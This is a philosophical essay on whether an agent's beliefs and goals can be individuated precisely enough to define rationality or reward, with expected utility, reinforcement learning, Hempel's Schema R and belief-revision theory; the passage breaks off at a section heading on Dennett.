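# Can an Agent's Goals and Beliefs Be Individuated Precisely Enough to Specify Rationality or Reward?

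## Beliefs, goals and rational choice: the basic ideas

In decision theory, rationality is a relation between what an agent does and what it believes and wants. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act, usually a person, though economists apply the word to firms and computer scientists apply it to programs. An action is rational when it is a good way for the agent to get what it wants, supposing that the world is as the agent believes it to be. So a rational action can turn out badly, and a person with false beliefs or peculiar tastes can still act rationally on them. The definition depends on the agent's beliefs and goals, but philosophers, economists and designers of learning machines have all had trouble saying exactly which beliefs and goals an agent has.

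Suppose Clara took her umbrella because she expected rain and wanted to stay dry. This explanation includes a belief (it will probably rain) and a goal (staying dry), and it tacitly assumes that Clara tends to do what makes sense given her beliefs and goals. If she had been so distracted that she picked up whatever was nearest the door, she would still have had the belief and the goal, but neither would explain why she took the umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard view is that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent does on a given occasion, though some philosophers dispute this.

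The explanation also leaves a lot unstated. Clara must believe that the umbrella works and that she will be outdoors when it rains. She must have no stronger wish that carrying the umbrella would frustrate, such as keeping both hands free. Listeners assume all this without noticing, and it is hard to say where the list of assumptions would end.

### Individuation: the boundary question and the grain question

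To individuate things of some kind is to say what counts as one of them and when two descriptions refer to the same one. A librarian who counts copies will report more books than one who counts titles, and both counts are correct. Beliefs and goals raise two separate difficulties of this sort.

The boundary question is which beliefs or goals belong to the agent's total set. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel doubted in 1965 that this set has any clear boundary. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who has lived in Germany all her life and may have no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming. She has heard of both places, but the question has never occurred to her. Whether her set includes a preference between them depends on what a preference is. If it is a judgement about which option is better, she has no such preference, because she has never made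 that judgement. If it is a disposition to choose, there may already be a fact about which state she would pick if she had to, and then the set includes a preference she has never noticed.

The grain question is how finely we must distinguish one belief, goal or outcome from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example in which you are going on an outing with friends and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. The suit is worth a lot to you if your friends go to the beach and very little if they go to the tennis courts, so a list of what you care about needs four entries (suit at the beach, suit at the courts, racquet at the beach, racquet at the courts) rather than two. There is no obvious reason to stop at four, since a bathing suit is worth more on a warm beach than on a cold one.

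### Judging an action and explaining it

Someone who calls Clara's choice rational may be evaluating it or explaining it. In the normative use of "rational", they judge whether the action was the right one given the agent's beliefs and goals. In the explanatory use, they assume that the agent is roughly rational in order to explain the action or predict the next one. In a different survey also titled *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Buchak distinguishes normative theorists, who ask whether people are rational, from what Buchak calls interpretive theorists, who assume that people are rational and infer their beliefs and desires from their behaviour.

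An observer who has to assume that people are rational to make sense of them can still find one of them irrational. Buchak shows how with another umbrella case. A man generally brings his umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but one day he leaves it at home although he thinks rain is almost certain. The natural conclusion is that he finds carrying an umbrella only a moderate burden compared with getting wet, and that he was careless, confused or weak of will that day. The explanatory assumption is that his preferences are loosely rational when taken together. The normative standard applies to each preference, so he can fall short of it on one day without undermining that assumption.

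The two uses also require different amounts of knowledge. An observer can explain the man's habit by finding a belief and a goal that fit most of what he does. But to call him irrational on the occasional day he leaves his umbrella behind, the observer has to be confident that the list of his beliefs and goals omits nothing that would make leaving it sensible. For example, he may have expected a friend to collect him by car at the front door.

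Thoma adds an action-guiding use, in which the agent consults a theory of rational choice while deciding what to do. A theory can be a good standard for judging choices but a poor guide to making them, for example if people are bad at the necessary calculations and do better with rules of thumb.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists make "a good way to get what one wants" precise by breaking a choice into parts. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that the agent can't control and that affects how things turn out. An outcome is what results from an act in a given state, described in the respects the agent cares about. The probability of a state usually measures how confident the agent is, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the world is in that state. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives. Utility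 differs from money, because an extra hundred pounds normally matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Utility also need not be selfish, because a person can prefer other people's good to her own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility works through Clara's kind of decision with the following figures.

| Act | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
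| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: utility 5 | dry but encumbered: utility 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: utility 0 | dry and unencumbered: utility 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs act A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

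If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and unencumbered, the order of the outcomes and their probabilities stay the same. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should leave it. What she should do therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. On the first set of figures, the nuisance of carrying the umbrella equals its benefit in the rain, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain exceeds one half. On the second set, the nuisance is twice the benefit, so the chance of rain has to exceed two thirds. The choice changes because the 60% forecast falls between these thresholds.

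Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which act is best, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days was warmer. Mathematicians call such a change a positive linear transformation. Two utility functions related in this way describe the same preferences.

### What a representation theorem establishes

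Few people can tell by introspection that staying dry with an umbrella is worth exactly 5. Decision theorists instead derive the numbers from preferences, using representation theorems. They start with the agent's preferences between many pairs of options and state axioms, which are conditions these preferences must meet. One is transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Theorists then prove that if the preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Such an agent can be described as maximising expected utility.

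The umbrella habit shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half, leaves it when the chance is lower, and is indifferent at exactly one half. We can set "wet" at 0 and "dry and unencumbered" at 10, which only fixes the scale. At a 50% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Since she is indifferent at that point, "dry but encumbered" must also be worth 5 to her. For someone who switches at two thirds, the same reasoning gives about 3.3.

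This derivation takes the probabilities as known, as does John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theorem. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The idea is that if a person would rather receive a prize if it rains than receive the same prize if a coin lands heads, she considers rain more likely than heads. In both theorems the preferences fix the utilities up to a positive linear transformation.

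These results show only that an agent can be described as an expected utility maximiser. The agent need not calculate anything, and the numbers need not correspond to anything in its head. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the same preferences also fit a description in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does not maximise expected utility. We therefore need a reason beyond the theorem to favour one description over the other.

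Theorists disagree about what a utility is. Realists, as Thoma calls them, take it to be a psychological quantity, typically strength of desire, which an agent has even when she fails to act on it. Constructivists take it to be a convenient summary of preferences. On their view, an agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function, so the only advice left is to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Whether her preferences violate them can depend on how finely a theorist describes the outcomes, because splitting one outcome into several (known as redescription) can make an apparent inconsistency disappear.

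### Reinforcement learning

Computer scientists use related terms for machines that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number, and adjusts its behaviour to receive larger totals in future. At each step the program is in some state, which is a description of its current situation, and it selects an action. "State" means something different here than it did in Clara's decision, where it was the weather, which she could not influence. A learning program's actions help determine its next state.

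A policy is a rule giving the action, or the probabilities of actions, that the agent takes in each situation. The reward function is a rule assigning a number to states, actions or histories. The return is the accumulated total of these rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

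where R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. Since neither the effects of an action nor the rewards are certain, the aim is a policy with the highest expected return. This has the same form as maximising expected utility, with the return in place of the utility.

Suppose a delivery robot can either drop off a nearby parcel for a reward of 1 on the next step, or fetch a distant one for a reward of 2 on the third step, with no reward before then. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the distant parcel contributes 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 to the return, so the robot does better to fetch it. With γ at 0.5, it contributes only 0.5, so the robot does better to drop off the nearby one. The reward function is the same in both cases, so it does not by itself determine what the robot should do.

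A utility function attributed to an agent and a reward function used to train one both assign numbers, but they serve different purposes. An observer infers the utility function from the agent's preferences, and if the agent keeps choosing differently, the observer was wrong about the agent. A designer writes the reward function before there is any trained behaviour to describe. If the trained machine then behaves in unwanted ways, the reward function may have been a bad choice, but it is not false. Training on a reward function also does not guarantee that the machine will have the goal its designer intended.

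Utility and reward also differ in what happens when a constant is added. Adding 2 to the utility of every outcome does not change which choice is best. Adding 2 to the reward at every step can. If a robot receives −1 for every step it spends in a maze, with no discounting, its best policy is to get out as fast as it can. With 2 added to each of those rewards, it receives +1 per step, and its best policy is never to leave, because the total added reward grows with the length of its stay.

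A designer who writes down every number in a reward function must still answer the boundary and grain questions by deciding which goals to include and which differences between situations to record. If the delivery robot's states do not distinguish wet parcels from dry ones, and the reward depends only on those states and the robot's actions, the designer cannot penalise a delivery specifically because the parcel arrived wet.

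Clara's neighbour can explain the umbrella with one belief and one goal, but a critic who calls her irrational assumes she has no other belief or goal that would excuse her. A theorist who assigns her utilities needs to know what counts as a single outcome, and a designer needs a reward for every situation the machine might reach in training. How definite must the sets of beliefs and goals be for each of these uses?

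## Hempel's argument that an agent's total beliefs and goals are too obscure

Carl Hempel came to the boundary question through a dispute about how historians explain what people did. He held that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given the circumstances and some general law. For example, a window pane broke because a stone hit it hard, and brittle things break when hit hard. In 1957, William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* that explanations of human action work differently. Hempel replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) that they fit his model. But to show this, he had to say what an agent's beliefs and goals are at a given time, and he decided that the complete set of either is too obscure to rely on in an explanation.

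### Dray's rational explanation

Dray takes an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who asked why Louis XIV withdrew military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688, when William of Orange was about to invade England. Trevelyan answers that Louis was annoyed with the English king, James II, who had refused his help. Louis also calculated that a landing by William would start a long civil war in England, which would leave Louis free to conquer Europe. The calculation was wrong, and Trevelyan calls the withdrawal the greatest mistake of Louis's life. But once we know what Louis expected, we can see why he withdrew the pressure.

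Dray calls this a rational explanation. The historian reconstructs the agent's calculation of how to reach his end in the circumstances as he saw them, and so shows that the action was "the thing to have done" for those reasons. This appraises the action, but only to a limited extent. The historian need not share Louis's beliefs or approve of his aims. She adds whatever unusual beliefs, purposes and principles the calculation requires until she can work through it herself and arrive at what he did. Louis need not have recited the steps. If someone sees immediately what to do, Dray accepts the calculation that person would have gone through if there had been time.

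Dray's historian can therefore stop adding beliefs once Louis's action makes sense, and never needs a complete list of what he believed.

### Schema R

Hempel objects that Dray's explanation has a gap in it. Suppose that withdrawing really was the thing to do, given Louis's beliefs and aims. That is a reason to think it would have been rational for him to withdraw. It is no reason to think that he did, because people often fail to do what it would be rational to do. On Hempel's view, an adequate explanation must supply grounds for believing that the event occurred. The missing premise is that the agent was, at least at the time, disposed to do whatever was rational. With that premise added, Hempel gets what he calls Schema R:

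1. A was in a situation of type C.
2. A was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do x.
4. Therefore, A did x.

Hempel takes the situation in line 1 to include not only A's surroundings but also the end A was pursuing, A's beliefs about the circumstances and the available means, and any moral, religious or other norms A was committed to.

Line 2 is a psychological description, which Hempel compares to a statement about someone's IQ. It attributes a bundle of dispositions, or tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. For example, someone allergic to ragweed tends to sneeze when pollen is about. A rational agent's dispositions are more complicated because the conditions that trigger them include the agent's own beliefs and goals.

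Line 3 replaces Dray's "the thing to do is x" with a generalisation about what rational agents in fact do. According to Patten's *Carl Hempel: Explanations by Reasons* (1973), the advantage Hempel claims over Dray is that he uses an empirical law instead of an evaluative principle. In Hempel's 1963 version, which *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) reproduces, a rational agent "will probably do x". The 1965 essay also allows for statistical tendencies, in which case the premises make line 4 likely but don't guarantee it.

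To show that appraisal does not help explain an action, Hempel considers how someone might challenge an explanation of this kind. The relevant question is whether A was inclined to think x was the best thing to do, not whether it actually was. Dray could accept much of this, since he too judges the reasons from the agent's point of view. But a person can have a good reason, recognise it as good and still not act on it, so line 2 adds something that Dray left out.

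### The information basis and the total objective

To say what makes an action rational, Hempel defines two sets of sentences. One, the information basis, represents all the empirical information available to the agent for the decision. It may be incomplete or false, and the agent need not have good evidence for it. If a man walks round a ladder because he believes, on no evidence, that walking under it brings bad luck, he is acting reasonably given that belief. To explain his detour, we need to know what he believed but not why he believed it.

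An agent's total objective combines a description of the end state she intends to bring about with the norms she will not violate in reaching it. For example, she may want the rent by Friday without stealing or breaking a promise. Robbing a shop might get her the money, but it would not achieve her total objective.

In the simplest cases, an action is rational if the information basis guarantees that it will achieve the total objective, or if no available alternative is more likely to achieve it. When side effects matter, describing the objective as a single end state is too crude, and the theorist needs a utility for each total outcome. If the agent also assigns probabilities to these outcomes, the usual criterion is to maximise expected utility.

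Hempel points out that even when an agent's beliefs and goals are fully specified, there may be no single rational action. Suppose you may draw one metal ball from either of two urns. One urn contains platinum and lead balls, the other gold and silver, and you don't know the proportions. Your utilities for platinum, gold, silver and lead are in the ratio 1000:100:10:1. Under maximin, a cautious rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is best, so you draw from the urn with gold and silver. Under maximax, an optimistic rule, you choose the option whose best outcome is best, so you draw from the urn with platinum and lead, even though your information and utilities are the same. Hempel uses this against Dray's phrase "the thing to do", but it is also a problem for line 3 of his own schema, which says that any rational agent will do x.

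### The speckled hens

Hempel suggests treating the rational agent as an idealisation, like the ideal gas. No real gas obeys the simple gas laws exactly, but many come close under the right conditions. The corresponding law for agents would be that they act optimally, by some stated criterion, given all their beliefs and objectives. To test this law on a real person, we have to know what "all their beliefs" covers. Hempel insists that this problem is conceptual as well as practical. Even if we could question someone for as long as we liked, we would still need a rule for deciding which answers to count among their beliefs.

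Hempel's argument starts from beliefs that a person can hold without ever having considered them. A man who believes that seven and five are twelve surely also believes that seven speckled hens and five more make twelve speckled hens, even if he never thinks about speckled hens. So his belief set includes more than what he has thought about.

Because a real person's powers of reasoning are limited, his belief set can't have closure, the property of containing every logical consequence of its members. For example, a chess player who knows the rules and can see the board has all the information she needs to work out the best move, but she may not know what it is.

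Hempel also observes that a person may accept one sentence but not another that is logically equivalent to it, meaning that neither could be true without the other. A watchman may agree that if the alarm is off, the door is locked, but hesitate when asked whether either the alarm is on or the door is locked. Hempel concludes that we can't specify what someone believes without attending to how we phrase it. This is a very fine-grained answer to the grain question, since two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances can still express different beliefs.

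We need a set of sentences that goes beyond what the person has considered but stops short of all its consequences. One proposal is to include every sentence that she would accept after any number of suitable questions and arguments, however complicated. This handles the case of the hens, because the man would agree at once. But it also includes the best chess move, because the player would accept that after enough coaching. If she played something else and lost, a belief that she could have reached only after three hours of coaching did not motivate her play. Hempel wants the set to contain possible motives for the action, so he rejects the proposal as too wide. He offers no other boundary, and says that where to draw one is an obscure question.

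Hempel adds only that similar observations apply to objectives, but examples are easy to find. Clara would not steal a stranger's umbrella even in a downpour, and the idea never occurs to her. The norm against stealing still seems to belong to her total objective, because it rules out something that would keep her dry. On the other hand, someone who wants to keep all her promises may have forgotten that she promised to ring her aunt on Tuesday. Ringing would serve her aim, but a wish to ring her aunt can't explain anything she does on Tuesday.

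Hempel treats the normative and explanatory uses of "rational" differently. In the normative use, a theorist specifies an information basis and a total objective and asks which action is best relative to them. The information basis can have closure here because the standard is what the information supports, and a person who misses one of its consequences falls short of that standard. In the explanatory use, the beliefs and objectives have to include what moved a particular person. Hempel says it would be self-defeating to build an explanatory model on the principle that rational agents act optimally on their total beliefs and objectives, because "this notion is simply too obscure".

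But the normative model avoids the difficulty only because someone has already specified the sentences it starts from. Closure adds their consequences but doesn't determine which sentences to start with. A critic who wants to call Louis XIV's withdrawal irrational has to decide what information Louis had, which raises the boundary question again. The difficulty arises whenever we evaluate or explain what a real person did.

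### The consciously rational agent

Hempel responds to this problem by considering only the beliefs and objectives that an agent consciously takes into account in reaching her decision. He calls her a consciously rational agent at a given time if her actions are rational relative to those beliefs and objectives. He applies this definition to the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck, who edited a telegram in 1870 to start a war with France.

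France had strongly opposed putting a prince from the Prussian royal family on the Spanish throne. Bismarck hoped the quarrel would lead to war, but the prince withdrew. At the spa of Ems, a French emissary then asked King William of Prussia to rule out the candidacy permanently. The king declined and sent Bismarck a telegram describing the exchange, letting him decide whether to publish it. Bismarck struck out words, without adding or altering any, so that the king appeared to have insulted the emissary.

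Bismarck explained his reasons in his memoirs. He thought Prussia's honour was at stake, that a loss of prestige would hold back German unification, and that a national war would bring the German peoples together. The chief of the General Staff had told him that waiting offered no military advantage. He also wanted the French to attack first, and expected the edited text to provoke them into it. The plan worked, and the French cabinet ordered mobilisation. On this account, he could publish the edited text, publish the original, or publish nothing, and he chose the only option he expected to succeed.

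Hempel finds that even this unusually well documented decision does not quite fit. The memoirs don't explain why the idea of editing the text occurred to Bismarck. He must also have considered other ways of cutting it, and he may have briefly thought of sending the information to the Prussian embassies but not to the press. If we infer that he thought these alternatives less promising because he would otherwise have chosen one of them, we are assuming that he was rational. The expectations we infer this way can't then serve as evidence that he was rational.

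The example raises further difficulties that Hempel does not discuss. In the passage he quotes, Bismarck says that his considerations were both "conscious and unconscious", and the model leaves no room for unconscious ones. The considerations in the memoirs also would not make the editing sensible by themselves, because Bismarck had to believe that newspapers would print the text and that people in Paris would hear about it. He may never have consciously thought about either. Without such beliefs, the action no longer looks like a good means to his end, but if we include them, we are again adding beliefs that the agent did not consider.

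Hempel thinks a competent engineer may come closer to the ideal. Her design problem has a definite range of permitted solutions, and its specification states the relevant probabilities and utilities and the criterion of rationality, such as maximising expected utility. The beliefs and objectives behind her decision are definite because they are written down, so we can take the specification as a full account of them and predict that she will find the theoretically best solution. The prediction still depends on her being alert enough to solve the problem and having no other aim, such as pleasing a client who prefers a different design.

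Hempel admits that fatigue, pain or worry can stop a person from being consciously rational, just as low temperature and high pressure stop a gas from behaving ideally. A physicist can state the conditions under which a gas behaves ideally in terms of a few measurable quantities, but we have only a vague and open-ended list of the conditions under which a person is consciously rational.

Hempel's most precise case is a betting experiment that Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel published in 1957. They asked each subject to choose repeatedly between two options, each of which offered a small gain or loss of money depending on a random event, such as the roll of a regular die with unusual markings. The experimenters described the random events and the sums carefully beforehand. Their theory assigned each subject a subjective probability for each random event and a utility for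 each gain or loss, and predicted that the subject would choose the option with the higher expected utility.

According to Hempel, the choices fitted the theory quite well. The subjective probabilities generally differed from the objective ones, even though a subject might know the latter, and the utilities were not proportional to the sums of money. So a subject could take a bet that was unfavourable in cash terms and still be maximising expected utility. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes claimed less for their experiments than Hempel's summary suggests. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, they confine the positive result to some individuals under appropriate conditions. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, noted the further complication that people who face the same options twice don't always make the same choice,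 even when nothing relevant seems to have changed.

These subjects were not consciously rational agents, because they normally had no idea what their subjective probabilities and utilities were and so could not have considered them. Hempel says that they acted as if they were trying to maximise expected utility, and he presents the experiment as an alternative to his model. The experiment also avoids the boundary question, because the theory needs numbers only for a few sums of money and a few random events. A subject's other beliefs could be ignored as long as they made no difference to such simple bets, but it is hard to be as confident that Bismarck's other beliefs could be ignored.

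### Beliefs that the agent overlooks

The argument about total sets is compatible with there being facts about what people believe, because vague concepts can have clear cases. Some men are clearly bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Similarly, the belief about the hens is clearly in the man's belief set, and the result of three hours' chess coaching is clearly not in the player's. Obscurity is a problem for principles that refer to the whole set, such as the principle that agents act optimally on all their beliefs, because one of the unclear cases might be the belief that makes a different action optimal.

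Hempel's discussion of a person's "real reason" for an action suggests how to settle some unclear cases of belief. He says that we should choose the conception of real reasons that most satisfactorily explains human conduct. We could treat "belief" in the same way. If psychologists found that people act on conclusions they can draw in a second or two but not on those that take an hour, that would be a good reason to draw the boundary of belief between the two. Philosophers have since proposed several boundaries.

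The consciously rational agent is harder to reconcile with what Hempel says about irrationality. He argues that there can be strong evidence against "A was a rational agent", even though observers assume rationality when they infer A's beliefs and goals. The evidence may show that A overlooked information she clearly believes, overlooked part of her total objective, or made a logical mistake in her calculation.

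Suppose a woman reads in the morning that a bridge is closed. That evening, tired and distracted, she sets off towards it. She still believes the bridge is closed but doesn't consciously take this into account. Her route is sensible relative to the beliefs she does take into account, so she counts as a consciously rational agent. The same is true of someone who overlooks one of her own goals. Of Hempel's examples of irrationality, only the mistake in calculation is irrational under his model. To call the woman irrational, he has to include the closure among her beliefs, so he needs a wider belief set than the one he adopted to avoid the obscurity of an agent's total beliefs.

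A critic doesn't need to know her total belief set, though. He only needs a clear case of something she believes, and the closure is one. As with the man who left his umbrella at home, the critic has to rule out other beliefs that would excuse her, but he doesn't have to decide what she believes about speckled hens.

### Baier's objections

In *Explaining the Actions of the Explainers*, Baier (1985) tests Schema R on Thomas Becket. Becket was chancellor to Henry II and lived a worldly life until Henry made him archbishop in 1162. He then resigned as chancellor, lived austerely and defended the church's privileges against the king, in a quarrel that ended with Becket's murder. The philosopher David Hume attributed his conduct to pride and ambition. Hume also says that Henry once pulled off Becket's coat in a London street and gave it to a beggar. Baier suggests that this may have shown Becket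 how little dignity he had as the king's chancellor.

The story helps us understand Becket, but it doesn't show that every rational agent in his position would have done the same. A proud and ambitious man could have kept both offices and remained the king's friend. Baier concludes that we can be satisfied with an explanation that shows an action was reasonable, even if other actions would have been just as reasonable. This is a strong objection to line 3 of the schema, especially since Hempel accepts that there may be several rational actions.

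Becket also seems to have changed his norms, but Schema R takes an agent's objectives as given when it is used to assess an action. Baier thinks this is hard to reconcile with Hempel's idea of a rational agent as one who responds to her own beliefs and goals, because such an agent should also be able to criticise and revise them. Hempel could reply that he never set out to explain changes of goal, and that line 1 should contain Becket's new norms once he had adopted them. But then we need to know when he adopted them, and while a person's norms are changing, it may be unclear which ones belong to the total objective.

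Baier also argues that line 2 risks becoming trivial. If "A was a rational agent" means only that A did the rational thing on this occasion, the statement is true whenever the beliefs and goals we attribute to A make the action rational, and we have no independent way to test it. If it means that A reliably acts with perfect rationality, it is false of human beings. Baier prefers to treat rationality as a lasting capacity, which people keep even when they use it badly. Hempel can partly answer this, because we can sometimes check whether a person was rested, had time to think and faced a clear problem, and so had a good chance of acting rationally. But as the case of Bismarck shows, we can rarely complete this check for the decisions that interest historians.

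Baier's remaining worry concerns unconscious motives, which Hempel allows as explanations. She imagines a woman who deceives people without gaining anything she would admit to wanting. A Freudian might explain the deceptions by an unconscious need to control what other people believe about her. If we can add goals that the agent doesn't admit to whenever an action looks irrational, we may be able to make any action rational. Baier notes that Freudians usually have independent evidence for the goals they attribute, such as dreams. Without such evidence, the only reason to accept the extra goal is that it explains the behaviour. Baier concludes that the schema is "more suitable for robots than for us" and seldom applies to what people consciously set out to do.

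### Davidson's reply

Davidson, who helped conduct the betting experiment, later criticized Hempel's account. Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, argues that Davidson borrowed an important insight about explanation from Hempel. Hempel had defended his view of action in a 1961 address, "Rational Action", when many philosophers denied that reasons are causes. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, credits Hempel as an early supporter of the view that reasons are causes. But in "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976), Davidson disagrees with him about the role of empirical laws. On Davidson's view, a person's reasons can cause an action even though no strict law covers events described in psychological terms.

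If so, line 3 of Schema R cannot be a strict law, however carefully we specify the agent's beliefs and goals. Hempel allowed for statistical tendencies, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes the boundary question less pressing for explanation. If it is enough to identify the belief and the goal that caused an action, a historian can say that Bismarck edited the telegram because he wanted a war and thought the edited text would provoke one, without listing the rest of his beliefs. Someone trying to predict what Bismarck would do on the day the telegram arrived would need to know much more, because some other belief or norm might have led him to leave the text alone.

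Davidson also holds that a normative concept of rationality is central to attributing beliefs and desires to people, whereas Hempel thought that any evaluative overtones of "rational agent" were inessential to its use in explanation. If Davidson is right, we can't first list a person's beliefs in neutral terms and then check whether she acts rationally on them, because listing them already relies on judgements about what it would make sense for her to believe. That may be why we are so sure about the speckled hens. We would struggle to understand a man who accepted that seven and five are twelve but doubted that this held for hens.

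## Which beliefs belong to an agent's belief set

Hempel wanted a person's belief set to include more than they have thought about but less than everything their beliefs imply, and he couldn't say where it should stop. Logicians and philosophers have since drawn the boundary in several places, most of them with one use of "belief" in mind. A boundary that works for judging a person's reasoning can be useless for explaining their actions.

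### Closed sets and belief bases

Logicians who study belief revision, the theory of how people should change their beliefs when they gain or lose information, mostly count everything that follows logically from an agent's beliefs as something the agent also believes. This property is called closure. The dominant theory, AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences with closure. So if Clara believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, she also believes that either Shakespeare or Charles Dickens wrote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes closure as an unrealistic idealisation that simplifies the logic.

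Given a few starting beliefs, closure under logical consequence determines exactly which others belong to the set, but no real person has the resulting belief set. Hempel's chess player would already know her best move. Anyone who contradicted herself would believe everything, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. A man with inconsistent beliefs about train times and a woman with inconsistent beliefs about her tax return would therefore have the same belief set.

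Closure also hides which beliefs depend on which. Ann believes that today is Sunday (p) and that if today is Sunday, the library is shut (if p then q), so she infers that the library is shut (q). Ben believes the same things, but he has walked past the library and seen the locked doors. Both then discover that they were reading last year's calendar, and they give up p without learning what day it is. Ann no longer has any reason to think the library is shut, but Ben still has one.

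We can represent the difference with belief bases, whose theory the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did much to develop. A belief base is a set of sentences that the agent believes independently of her other beliefs, and it normally leaves out some of its logical consequences. Ann's base is {p, if p then q} and Ben's is {p, if p then q, q}, which have the same consequences. To remove p, we find the largest subset of each base that doesn't imply p. Ann is left with {if p then q}, which doesn't imply q. Ben is left with {if p then q, q}, so he still believes q, that the library is shut.

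The closed set that Ann and Ben share doesn't determine either result. If p and q are the only basic sentences in the language, the set has two largest parts that don't imply p, one containing q and the other containing "p if and only if q". AGM theorists therefore add a selection function, which picks the parts most worth keeping, and the agent retains whatever those parts have in common. If the function selects only the part with q, we get Ben's result. If it selects both, the agent keeps only "if p then q" and its consequences, which is Ann's result. So AGM theorists can describe both people only by adding something to the list of what they believe, and that addition is needed to predict that Ann will now set off for the library while Ben stays at home.

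Closure causes a further problem when someone regains a belief she has lost. Suppose a reader believes a book's claim that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. In AGM, she must now believe again in both the son and the daughter. Her original closed set contained the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", because it followed from her belief that Cleopatra had both. She can stop believing that Cleopatra had a child without giving up this conditional, so AGM retains it, and both beliefs return when she learns that Cleopatra had a child. If her beliefs are instead represented by a base containing only "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", she gives up both sentences when she stops believing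 that Cleopatra had a child, and neither comes back.

Ben's locked doors make it easy to say what belongs in his base. It's harder to say whether Clara's belief that umbrellas keep off rain is independent or rests on her belief that they are waterproof. In this theory, a person still believes every consequence of her base, so the base records what her beliefs rest on but doesn't change which beliefs AGM includes in her belief set.

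### Stored beliefs and tacit beliefs

Some philosophers of mind think that people have something like a belief base. These representationalists hold that believing something ordinarily means having a representation with that content stored in one's mind. Eric Schwitzgebel, who opposes the view, describes one difficulty with it in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). In his example, Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree to any of these if asked and be surprised to find it false. But her mind can't store infinitely many representations.

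In the 1970s and 1980s, representationalists such as Hartry Field and William Lycan distinguished core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from them. A belief set would then contain both. This gives the right answer in Hempel's cases, since the man can work out the sum about the speckled hens at once but the chess player can't work out the best move.

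People don't already believe everything they could work out almost immediately. For example, a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly see that 112, whose digits add up to 4, is not divisible by 3. But most people who know the rule had no belief about whether 112 is divisible by 3 until they added its digits. Schwitzgebel uses Robert Audi's (1994) distinction between dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but isn't thinking about, such as a sleeping woman's belief about her own address. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that the person doesn't yet have. Before adding the digits, someone who knows the rule has only a disposition to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3.

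Speed doesn't separate the two. Someone may need a second to work out the fact about 112 and a minute to remember the name of her first teacher, yet she already had the belief about the teacher. We might say instead that her mind had stored the name but not the fact about 112. But the man's mind hadn't stored the fact about the hens either, and Hempel was sure that the man believed it. The hens and 112 seem to differ only in how much work the person has to do, and Schwitzgebel accepts that Audi's distinction has fuzzy borders. So a time limit on inferences might help predict action, but it wouldn't match what we ordinarily call belief.

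Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could tell which beliefs are core. Cynthia may have stored "there's beer in the fridge" or "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", or both, or neither. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, price and location, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them. Storing even 1% would take ten million representations. An experimenter could measure how quickly she answers questions about beer and about Lucky Lager, but her response times also depend on how long she takes to process the words. This is a good objection to a sharp line between stored and derived beliefs, though a mind might store a great deal of information without such a line. Which sentence Cynthia had stored hardly matters for explaining why she went to the fridge.

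### Dennett's argument against a boundary in the middle

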